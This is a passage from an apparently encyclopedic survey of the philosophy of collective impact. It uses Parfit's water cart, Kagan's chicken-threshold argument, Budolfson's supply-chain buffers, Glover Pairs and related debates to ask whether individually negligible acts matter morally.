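The same comparison applies to the water cart, which already holds some water when a donor arrives. That water may have come from other donors or from rain running off a gutter. Parfit asked how its source could affect whether she should add her pint. On C10 the source could matter a great deal, because rain is not a member of any group.

This argument is strong for anyone who already thinks half a millilitre of water helps a thirsty man. But a defender of (A), the principle that pain cannot get imperceptibly better or worse, can agree that the source of the water is irrelevant and conclude that the donor has no reason to pour in either case.

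Parfit also claimed that a plausible appeal to groups is "parasitic on the appeal to single acts". The section that was to argue for this is missing from the draft, but Parfit gives two reasons in a note. First, to say who belongs to a group, we must leave out people whose acts have no effect, so we must ask what each act does. Second, we need to know how strong each member's reason is. An equal share of the total is the right measure only if one more act does as much good as the average act. Otherwise, we should go by what the extra act does. Parfit still saw a practical use for thinking about groups. A driver with a faulty exhaust may feel nothing about his tiny effect on each neighbour, and remembering that he is one of many people who are together damaging his neighbours' lungs may help.

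### Intention, fairness and a useless quarter

Philosophers who doubt that one pint makes a difference cannot return, as Parfit did, to explaining the duty by single acts. Some have looked for a better account of what it is to take part in what a group does. In his 2000 book *Complicity*, Christopher Kutz argued that taking part depends on intention. Someone who fills a bucket so that the others can mix sand with the water is helping to build a sandcastle, unlike someone who fills it to pour over a friend's head. On his view, people who act with the intention of doing their part are joint authors of what the group does, and are accountable for it even if their own acts made no difference. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other owes the gardener some response too.

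Nefsky pointed out that the second friend did nothing she ought not to have done, so a person can be accountable for a result without having had a reason to act differently. Nefsky's main objection is that Kutz's account assumes what the donor doubts. The donor wants to know why she should pour if it will not help. Telling her that she would be doing her part in relieving the men's thirst does not answer her question, because a useless act does not seem to be part of that project. Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem.

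Kutz sometimes allows that people can do their part by expressing support. That avoids the superfluity problem, but the donor could then keep her water and do her part by wearing a T-shirt supporting the project. Nefsky calls this the disconnect problem. An adequate account must give the donor a reason to pour her water into the cart, because pouring relieves the men if enough people do it.

Garrett Cullity, in a paper from the same year, appealed to fairness. He argued that the donors as a group ought to relieve the men, and that it is unfair for a donor to leave the work to others. On his view the unfairness begins only when others are already contributing, so fairness gives the first donor no reason to pour. Nefsky doubts that it gives later donors a reason either. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill, one of whom is as weak as a two-year-old. His pushing doesn't move the car any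 faster or make it easier for the rest. If he could do something useful, perhaps he should, but pushing is not his fair share of the work. If the unfairness is only that a donor who keeps her pint has more water than those who gave theirs away, she could remove it by pouring her pint on the ground.

The comparison is not quite fair to Cullity, because only one of the people pushing the car is that weak, while every donor has the same single pint. Nefsky agrees that if thousands of equally weak people could move the car together, each would have a reason to push. She takes this as a sign that their efforts are not really superfluous, and thinks we need to explain why.

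She argues that other moral theories need the same explanation. Giving water to thirsty men seems generous, but only foolish if the water will not help them. A Kantian can object to a policy of refusing to help people in need, but a donor who keeps her pint follows that policy only if pouring it would have helped.

In *Participation and Superfluity* (2020), Wieland and van Oeveren proposed an account that does not depend on anyone's intentions. They distinguish the outcome we care about, relief of the men's thirst, from the underlying quantity that produces it, the water in the cart. You take part in relieving the thirst if you add water and the men are relieved because enough others add water too. On this account, you have a reason to do what makes you a participant in a group that benefits people. A pint adds to the water, so the donor counts as a participant whether or not her pint itself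 relieves anyone.

Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replied with a case about a vending machine. Three walkers, A, B and C, meet two starving hikers who have no money. The machine sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. A is carrying a single five-dollar bill, B a ten and C only a quarter. The walkers put in their money and then press a button, and the machine releases as many bars as the total will buy.

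| Who else pays | Total without C | Bars | Total with C's quarter | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 0 | $0.25 | 0 |
| A | $5 | 1 | $5.25 | 1 |
| B | $10 | 2 | $10.25 | 2 |
| A and B | $15 | 3 | $15.25 | 3 |

On Wieland and van Oeveren's account, C has a moral reason to put the quarter in the machine because it adds to the money that buys the food, even though the quarter itself never buys the hikers anything. Nefsky finds this implausible. She suspects that their account seems right about the water cart only because we are already half inclined to think that a pint helps.

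Even if C did have such a reason, the disconnect problem would return. A donor who added one drop from her pint, or a single molecule, would also add to the water and so count as a participant, even though the men would stay thirsty if everyone gave only a drop. The account also doesn't distinguish the ordinary cart from one that a perfectly reliable machine will top up regardless of what the donors do. Nefsky thinks that the donors must have a stronger reason to pour when the men's relief depends on them.

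A defender could add a requirement that contributions of the same size would achieve something if enough people made them. With only three walkers, pints would meet this requirement but quarters would not. The donor's reason to give would then depend on what contributions like hers can achieve, though, which is close to Nefsky's proposal.

### Helping without making a difference

People often think of a vote as real progress towards electing a candidate without supposing that it will decide the election. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argued that they are getting something right. She developed the idea in a 2017 paper, and Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out her conditions. The act must be of a kind that could be part of what causes the outcome. It could then help if, at the time of acting, three things are true:

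- The outcome may come about.
- The outcome may fail to come about.
- If it fails, this may be at least partly because there were not enough acts of that kind.

Nefsky illustrates the last condition with a driver who has paid for parking until six o'clock, after which parking is free. She puts in more money anyway. The police see a time after six on the meter and leave her alone, so the extra money is part of the reason she gets no ticket. But she was never at risk of a ticket for lack of money, so the extra money did not help. *The problem of collective impact* (Asker 2023) gives the example of passengers bailing out a sinking ship that has infallible automatic pumps. Their bailing may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but the pumps would have kept it afloat anyway.

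A donor who arrives early meets all three conditions. The men may or may not get enough water, and if they don't, one cause may be that too few people poured. A donor who arrives when the cart is full does not meet the conditions. This is the right result, because more pouring cannot bring the men any more relief.

The last donor is harder to account for. If 999 pints are in the cart and one more changes nothing, the men's relief is already certain, so her pint cannot help. Parfit thought that every one of the nine hundred ought to pour. Nefsky has a similar intuition that the last of the Harmless Torturers has some reason not to turn the dial, even though the full harm is by then inevitable. She treats this as a separate problem, about why we should avoid being a cause of harm that will happen anyway.

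Asker argues that the account also fails standards Nefsky set for its rivals, including that the reason should be strong enough to outweigh a minor convenience. Fanciullo objects that the account makes too much depend on where the rest of the water comes from. In his first case there are no other donors, and a mechanism will release either 9,999 pints or none. The men are as likely to get enough water as in the original case, and if they don't, it will be because the cart held too little. Yet adding a pint seems pointless, because the outcome depends entirely on the mechanism.

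Nefsky could reply that her condition concerns a lack of acts, and that a mechanism does not act. Fanciullo then replaces the single mechanism with 9,999 mechanisms, each holding one pint and each as likely to release it as one of the original donors was to pour. Nefsky's reply would imply that the donor has no reason to add her pint, although it would play the same causal role as before. This would be so even if everyone else on earth were in the desert and would die without enough water.

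In Fanciullo's last case, the other people are unwilling to give their water, but they are standing on a slippery floor, and each may fall and accidentally throw a pint into the cart. Throwing water by accident is presumably still an act, so Nefsky's account implies that you have as much reason to pour as you would among willing donors. Fanciullo finds this case much more like the case of the 9,999 mechanisms. Nefsky could require the acts to be intentional, but she would then have to explain why other people's intentions affect whether your pint helps. Parfit's comparison of rain with gifts suggests that they don't affect this. Fanciullo suspects that they might, if your reason to pour depends on the others being willing to pour as long as enough people join in. He does not commit to the view that any of the donors has a reason to pour.

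## Adding up tiny benefits and tiny chances across many people

By 1988 Parfit thought that a donor should pour because of what her own pint does, whoever else is pouring. The strength of her reason then depends on how much good one pint does. Suppose that a whole pint relieves a man's thirst by an amount r, and that every thousandth of a pint helps him equally. One donor's pint relieves each man by r/1000, and there are a thousand men, so the total is

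1,000 × r/1000 = r

She would do the same amount of good by giving her whole pint to one man. With a million donors and a million men, each man would gain a thousandth as much from her pint, but a thousand times as many men would gain, so the total would still be r.

Parfit stipulates that every drop helps equally. Without that stipulation, a pint's average effect (the total relief divided by the number of pints) can differ from its marginal effect (the extra relief from adding one more pint to what is already in the cart). The table gives the marginal effect under four assumptions about thirst. In each case, a whole pint gives a man r of relief, so a thousand pints give 1,000r in total.

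| How a man's relief builds up | Total good done by one more pint |
|---|---|
| Every drop helps equally | r |
| Each drop helps less than the one before, down to nothing at a full pint | Almost 2r for the first pint, about r for the five-hundredth, r/1000 for the last |
| Relief comes in ten equal jumps, at the same points for all the men | 100r for one pint in every hundred, nothing for the rest |
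| Relief comes in ten equal jumps, at scattered points that differ from man to man | About r |

The second row is probably closest to real thirst, and there the last donor might do more good by using her water for washing. In the third row, a donor who doesn't know where the jumps come has a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing 100r of good, so the expected good is again r. In the fourth row, the good she does hardly depends on chance. The thousand men have ten thousand jumps between them, spread over a thousand pints, so a typical pint takes about ten men past a jump and relieves each by r/10.

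This partly fills the gap that Carlson and colleagues found in Barnett's argument, which did not show whether a particular donor's pint relieves anybody. If a thousand pints do 1,000r of good, the average pint does r, so a donor who has no idea whether hers is better or worse than average should expect it to do r.

### One chance in twenty-five

Kagan reasons similarly about what he calls triggering cases, in which most contributions change nothing but one that crosses a threshold changes a great deal. His main example is a shopper deciding whether to buy a chicken. He assumes that a chicken's suffering on a factory farm outweighs the shopper's pleasure in eating it. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so the shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order that makes 25 more chickens suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering,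 which outweighs the pleasure of the meal. Kagan doesn't know how large real orders are, but he thinks the size doesn't matter, because if every Tth purchase triggers an order for T chickens, the expected harm is still one chicken's suffering.

The shopper's place in the queue doesn't matter. If exactly 50 people buy chickens that day, any one of them could have prevented the second order by staying away. If 67 people do, none of them could have prevented it, not even the fiftieth, because the next customer would have triggered the order instead. So the 1 in 25 is the chance that the day's total is a multiple of 25.

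Kagan gets this figure by assuming that the shopper has no special information about the total. He describes an exception in which the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption phone him with proof that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. His purchase would bring the total to 67, which is not a multiple of 25, so it would make no difference. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to his purchase, apart from any encouragement it gives to other buyers.

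### Twenty thousand T-shirts

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued that shoppers usually do have relevant information, even without the phone call. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement with the slogan "HOORAY FOR CONSEQUENTIALISM!" The shirts cost almost nothing to make. Richard prints 20,000 at the start of every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour, who burns them in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 shirts in a month, not counting those the neighbour takes, he would print 25,000 the next month.

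The threshold here is the 18,001st sale, which adds 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being that sale. But Richard's sales have never come within 2,000 of the threshold, so the real chance is far smaller and the expected effect of buying a shirt is essentially zero.

Budolfson thinks meat production works in a similar way. Wholesalers and supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog-food plants or for rendering into animal feed, and this buffer absorbs small changes in demand. It doesn't have to be as big as Richard's if it is reliable. Farmers may also respond weakly to any signal that does reach them. Many American ranchers raise as many cattle as they can afford and cope with bad prices by feeding the herd less, so a one-cent price change would hardly alter the number of animals. Crossing a threshold would then do too little harm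 to make up for how rarely it happens.

He also points out the odd implication that if waste in the supply chain makes buying meat harmless, factory farmers could free their customers from blame by deliberately breeding and wasting even more animals.

In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden replied that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them. Kagan had already allowed that the thresholds might be very far apart, since a bigger effect can compensate for a smaller chance. Hedden also thinks Budolfson considers too short a period when discussing the ranchers. Lower profits this year leave less money for cattle next year, and may persuade some people to switch to sheep or not to start ranching.

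Hedden also questions whether real shoppers have the information given in the T-shirt case, which specifies both the threshold and the usual sales. Someone buying chicken would need to know roughly how many chickens the world eats and where the thresholds lie once all the buffers have had their effect. Hedden doubts that even industry experts know where those thresholds lie. Knowing that buffers exist isn't enough to work out how close the next threshold is.

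In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell added that we can be confident of being far from a threshold only if total consumption is stable or predictable. People considering giving up factory-farmed meat for moral reasons should be quite unsure how many others are about to do the same. Chappell thinks people can reasonably dispute this.

Budolfson is right that the 1/T figure doesn't follow from arithmetic alone, as Hedden concedes. The remaining question, how far production falls in the long run when people buy less, is largely empirical. The case against buying a chicken can also hold even if the expected effect of a purchase is much smaller than the average effect. Hedden notes that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, an expected increase in production of about 0.01 chickens is enough to make the purchase wrong.

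### Do these objections reach the cart?

The men share all the water put into the cart, so no slack can absorb a pint, as a butcher or a dog-food plant can absorb a small change in demand for meat. A donor may know exactly how many pints are already in the cart, which is more than Kagan's shopper knows about the day's sales. But if relief comes in jumps, she can be sure that her pint does nothing only if she also knows how much water brings each man to his next jump.

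She would be in the same position as Richard's customers if everyone knew that thirst does not ease at all between nine-tenths of a pint and a whole pint. The last hundred donors could then keep their water. Parfit rules this out by stipulating that every drop helps equally.

Hedden himself describes a case that expected value cannot handle. Infinitely many people each have a switch. If only finitely many flip their switches, everyone goes to heaven forever, and if infinitely many do, everyone goes to hell. One more flip can never turn a finite number of flips into an infinite one, so each person has no chance of making things worse. This problem doesn't arise for Parfit's water cart, which has only a thousand donors.

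Hedden's other concession, about outcomes that are on a par, might apply to Parfit's case. Two outcomes are on a par if neither is better but they are not exactly equally good. If each additional pint left the men's situation on a par with what it was before, a thousand pints could improve it even though no single pint crossed a threshold. Hedden argues that people should still contribute, on one attractive theory of how to choose between such outcomes.

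Nefsky also objects that even if an act might do harm, the harm it risks may be tiny. She imagines a single victim and a thousand torturers, each of whom gets a back massage for taking part. If each torturer's expected harm is only a fifth of a barely perceptible difference in pain, taking part seems justified on an expected-value calculation for every one of them. Chappell replies in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that a tiny increase in pain could outweigh a short massage if it lasted for decades, and that harm may count for more when the victim is already very badly off. If the massages together do outweigh the victim's agony, the difficulty lies in the idea that many small pleasures can outweigh one person's great suffering, rather than in how little difference each torturer makes.

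T. M. Scanlon's transmitter-room case raises the same question. *Thought experiment 11* (Edmonds, 2025) describes a version in which an engineer is trapped under a transmitter during the World Cup and receives repeated electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for billions of viewers for half an hour. It seems right to rescue him, however many people are watching. If the viewers' small losses don't simply add up, perhaps a thousand reliefs of r/1000 don't have the moral weight of one relief of r.

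### Glover Pairs

Parfit thought that tiny benefits to many people add up. Suppose that each donor carried her pint into the desert and gave it to one man, instead of pouring it into the cart. Each donor would then affect one man instead of many, but every man would still drink a pint. Parfit called two such cases a Glover Pair, after Glover's bandits. The torturers' old and new methods form another pair. Parfit claimed that the two cases in a pair are morally equivalent. On his view, a donor has equal reason to give her pint to one man or to pour it into the cart, and the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days.

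He allowed that some wrongdoers may deserve more blame than others. A soldier who kills civilians with a bayonet may show a worse character than a bomber who knowingly kills them from above the clouds, though the soldier's act is no worse. Similarly, some of the torturers' new recruits might have refused to torture one victim all day, and so may deserve less blame.

Parfit expected people to resist the equivalence, because we are more moved by help that goes to one person. He compared giving to Oxfam, which may help many people very slightly, with giving to a scheme like Adopt-a-Child, which makes a large difference to at least one child but loses more of the money to administration. Donors who insist on a visible effect therefore do less good. His remedy was to imagine the combined effect falling on one person. A driver with a faulty exhaust, for example, should picture one person breathing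 all the pollution he causes.

The World Cup case is not a direct counterexample to this. Parfit accepted that an outcome can be better because it shares burdens more fairly, even if the total burden is greater. In a Glover Pair, the final distribution is the same either way, whereas in the World Cup case the engineer and the viewers end up with very different burdens. But this defence works only if we compare everyone's acts together. If only one donor has water to give, giving one man a whole pint produces a different distribution from giving a thousand men an extra drop each.

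### Zoe's pint

Barnett considers the thought that concentrated aid, such as a full pint for someone who has none, matters more than diffuse aid, such as one drop each for ten thousand people who already have some water. He finds it attractive even if the two relieve equal amounts of suffering. To test it, he adapts an argument of Parfit's to his staircase of canteens. There are now 10,001 equally thirsty travellers, and an extra step at the bottom with an empty canteen. We must choose between two arrangements:

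| Traveller | Drops in Alphabetical | Drops in Downshift |
|---|---|---|
| Aaron | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Next in the alphabet | 9,999 | 9,998 |
| … | … | … |
| Last but one | 1 | 0 |
| Zoe | 0 | 10,000 |

Downshift gives Zoe a whole pint she would otherwise go without, while Alphabetical gives everyone else one drop more. If concentrated aid matters more, we should choose Downshift. Yet both arrangements use the same canteens and have one traveller on each step, so it is hard to see why either should be better.

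Alex Voorhoeve's account of competing claims offers a reason. As Barnett explains it, everyone who stands to gain from a decision has a claim, which is stronger the more that person has at stake. A weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if its holder would be permitted to satisfy her own claim instead of the other person's. Nobody may take one drop for herself if that means another person goes without a pint. The claims to a drop are therefore irrelevant, however many there are, and we must choose Downshift.

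John Halstead objected that this verdict depends on which other options are available. If we could choose any arrangement, each traveller might end up on the top step or the bottom one, so everyone would have a whole pint at stake. Zoe's claim would no longer stand out, and Downshift would no longer be preferable to Alphabetical, although neither arrangement had changed. Barnett leaves the question open.

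*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) sets out Parfit's more general argument against always favouring the large benefit. If we always choose to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of others another minute each, everyone can end up worse off. Suppose each of a million people in turn receives the extra year while the others go without their minute. Each person gains one year but misses 999,999 minutes, which is about 1.9 years.

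With a thousand men and a thousand pints, the same procedure does no damage, because each man gains one pint and misses a thousandth of a pint on each of the thousand turns, including his own, which adds up to one pint. The preference for concentrated aid does damage when concentrating it wastes something, as with the administrative costs of Adopt-a-Child. Someone can still reply that the argument counts only against a repeated policy, and that a single choice in Zoe's favour needn't be part of one.

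### May someone kill a harmless torturer?

Whether tiny harms add up also affects what people may do to prevent them, because defensive force has to be proportionate. McMahan holds that a victim must put up with a wrongful and painful pinch if the only way to avoid it is to kill the person pinching. A Harmless Torturer does less than that to each of his thousand victims, so killing him looks grossly disproportionate if we consider the victims separately. But if we add up the pain he inflicts on all of them, it equals the pain of torturing one person into agony, and killing someone who does that could well be proportionate.

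In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, a 2021 chapter, Jeff McMahan suggests that a person who would inflict a tiny harm on each of many people seems liable to be killed in some cases but not in others. The person's liability can depend on how others might be acting, or on further features of the situation.

This contrasts with Parfit's treatment of the torturer's nephew, where it made no moral difference whether lightning or other torturers had primed the machines. The two views are compatible if liability to be killed depends on more than how wrong the act is. But anyone who accepts both can't infer that a torturer's victims may kill him just from the total pain he causes.

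### Fish, light bulbs and carbon

Edmonds quotes McMahan as saying that Parfit's cases are "ubiquitous in various forms in real life", and mentions leaving a light on and eating meat. He assumes that one person's choice to eat meat won't change the number of animals killed, a point Kagan and Budolfson dispute. The real cases also differ from the cart in ways that affect how much reason an individual has to act.

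Kagan imagines a village that lives off the fish in a small lake. The stock can sustain itself if everyone keeps to a fixed catch, and one extra fish makes no difference, but if several dozen people each take one more, the population crashes. Overfishing that stops short of this threshold does the lake no lasting damage, so the case differs from Parfit's water cart, which does the thirsty men some good even when half full. The villagers hold back because they might cause the crash, and they would lose that reason if they knew they were well below the threshold. In Parfit's Fisherman's Dilemma, each fisherman imposes a trivial financial loss on each of the others. This is closer to the cart, and it avoids the dispute about unnoticeable pain because a small loss of money is a loss whether or not anyone notices it.

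Leaving a light on may have even less effect. Budolfson argues that switching off the lights in one house changes the local voltage too little for power producers to measure, and that the change on the meter is lost to rounding when the company adds up its readings. He concludes that the expected effect on the amount of power produced is close to zero. Glover's example of a heater that prolonged a power cut by a hundredth of a second was different because he assumed a shortage, in which the community felt the combined effect of all the extra demand.

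Carbon dioxide is more like the water, because each person's emissions mix with everyone else's and any effects are spread very widely. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, cites John Broome's estimate that one drive in an SUV does a dollar's worth of expected harm. But Venkatesh argues this is too high, because some of the emissions would happen anyway. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, firms must buy permits to emit, and the number of permits is limited. If you cut your emissions, the firms that supply you need fewer permits, and other firms buy them and emit instead. The same happens if people will eventually burn all the fossil fuel there is, since someone else will burn what one person leaves.

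The expected-value argument can't restore the full dollar. It counts a small chance of crossing a threshold, but your restraint doesn't change that chance if another emitter is certain to emit in your place. Venkatesh doubts that this replacement is ever complete, because many emissions need no permit and some fuel may stay in the ground. Still, cutting a tonne probably reduces the total by less than a tonne, so what you give up may outweigh the expected good, even if it would be best for everyone to cut back.

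In Parfit's example, if a donor keeps her pint of water instead of adding it to the cart, nobody else replaces it. Some environmentalists try to put themselves in a similar position by buying emission permits and retiring them, so that no firm can use them.
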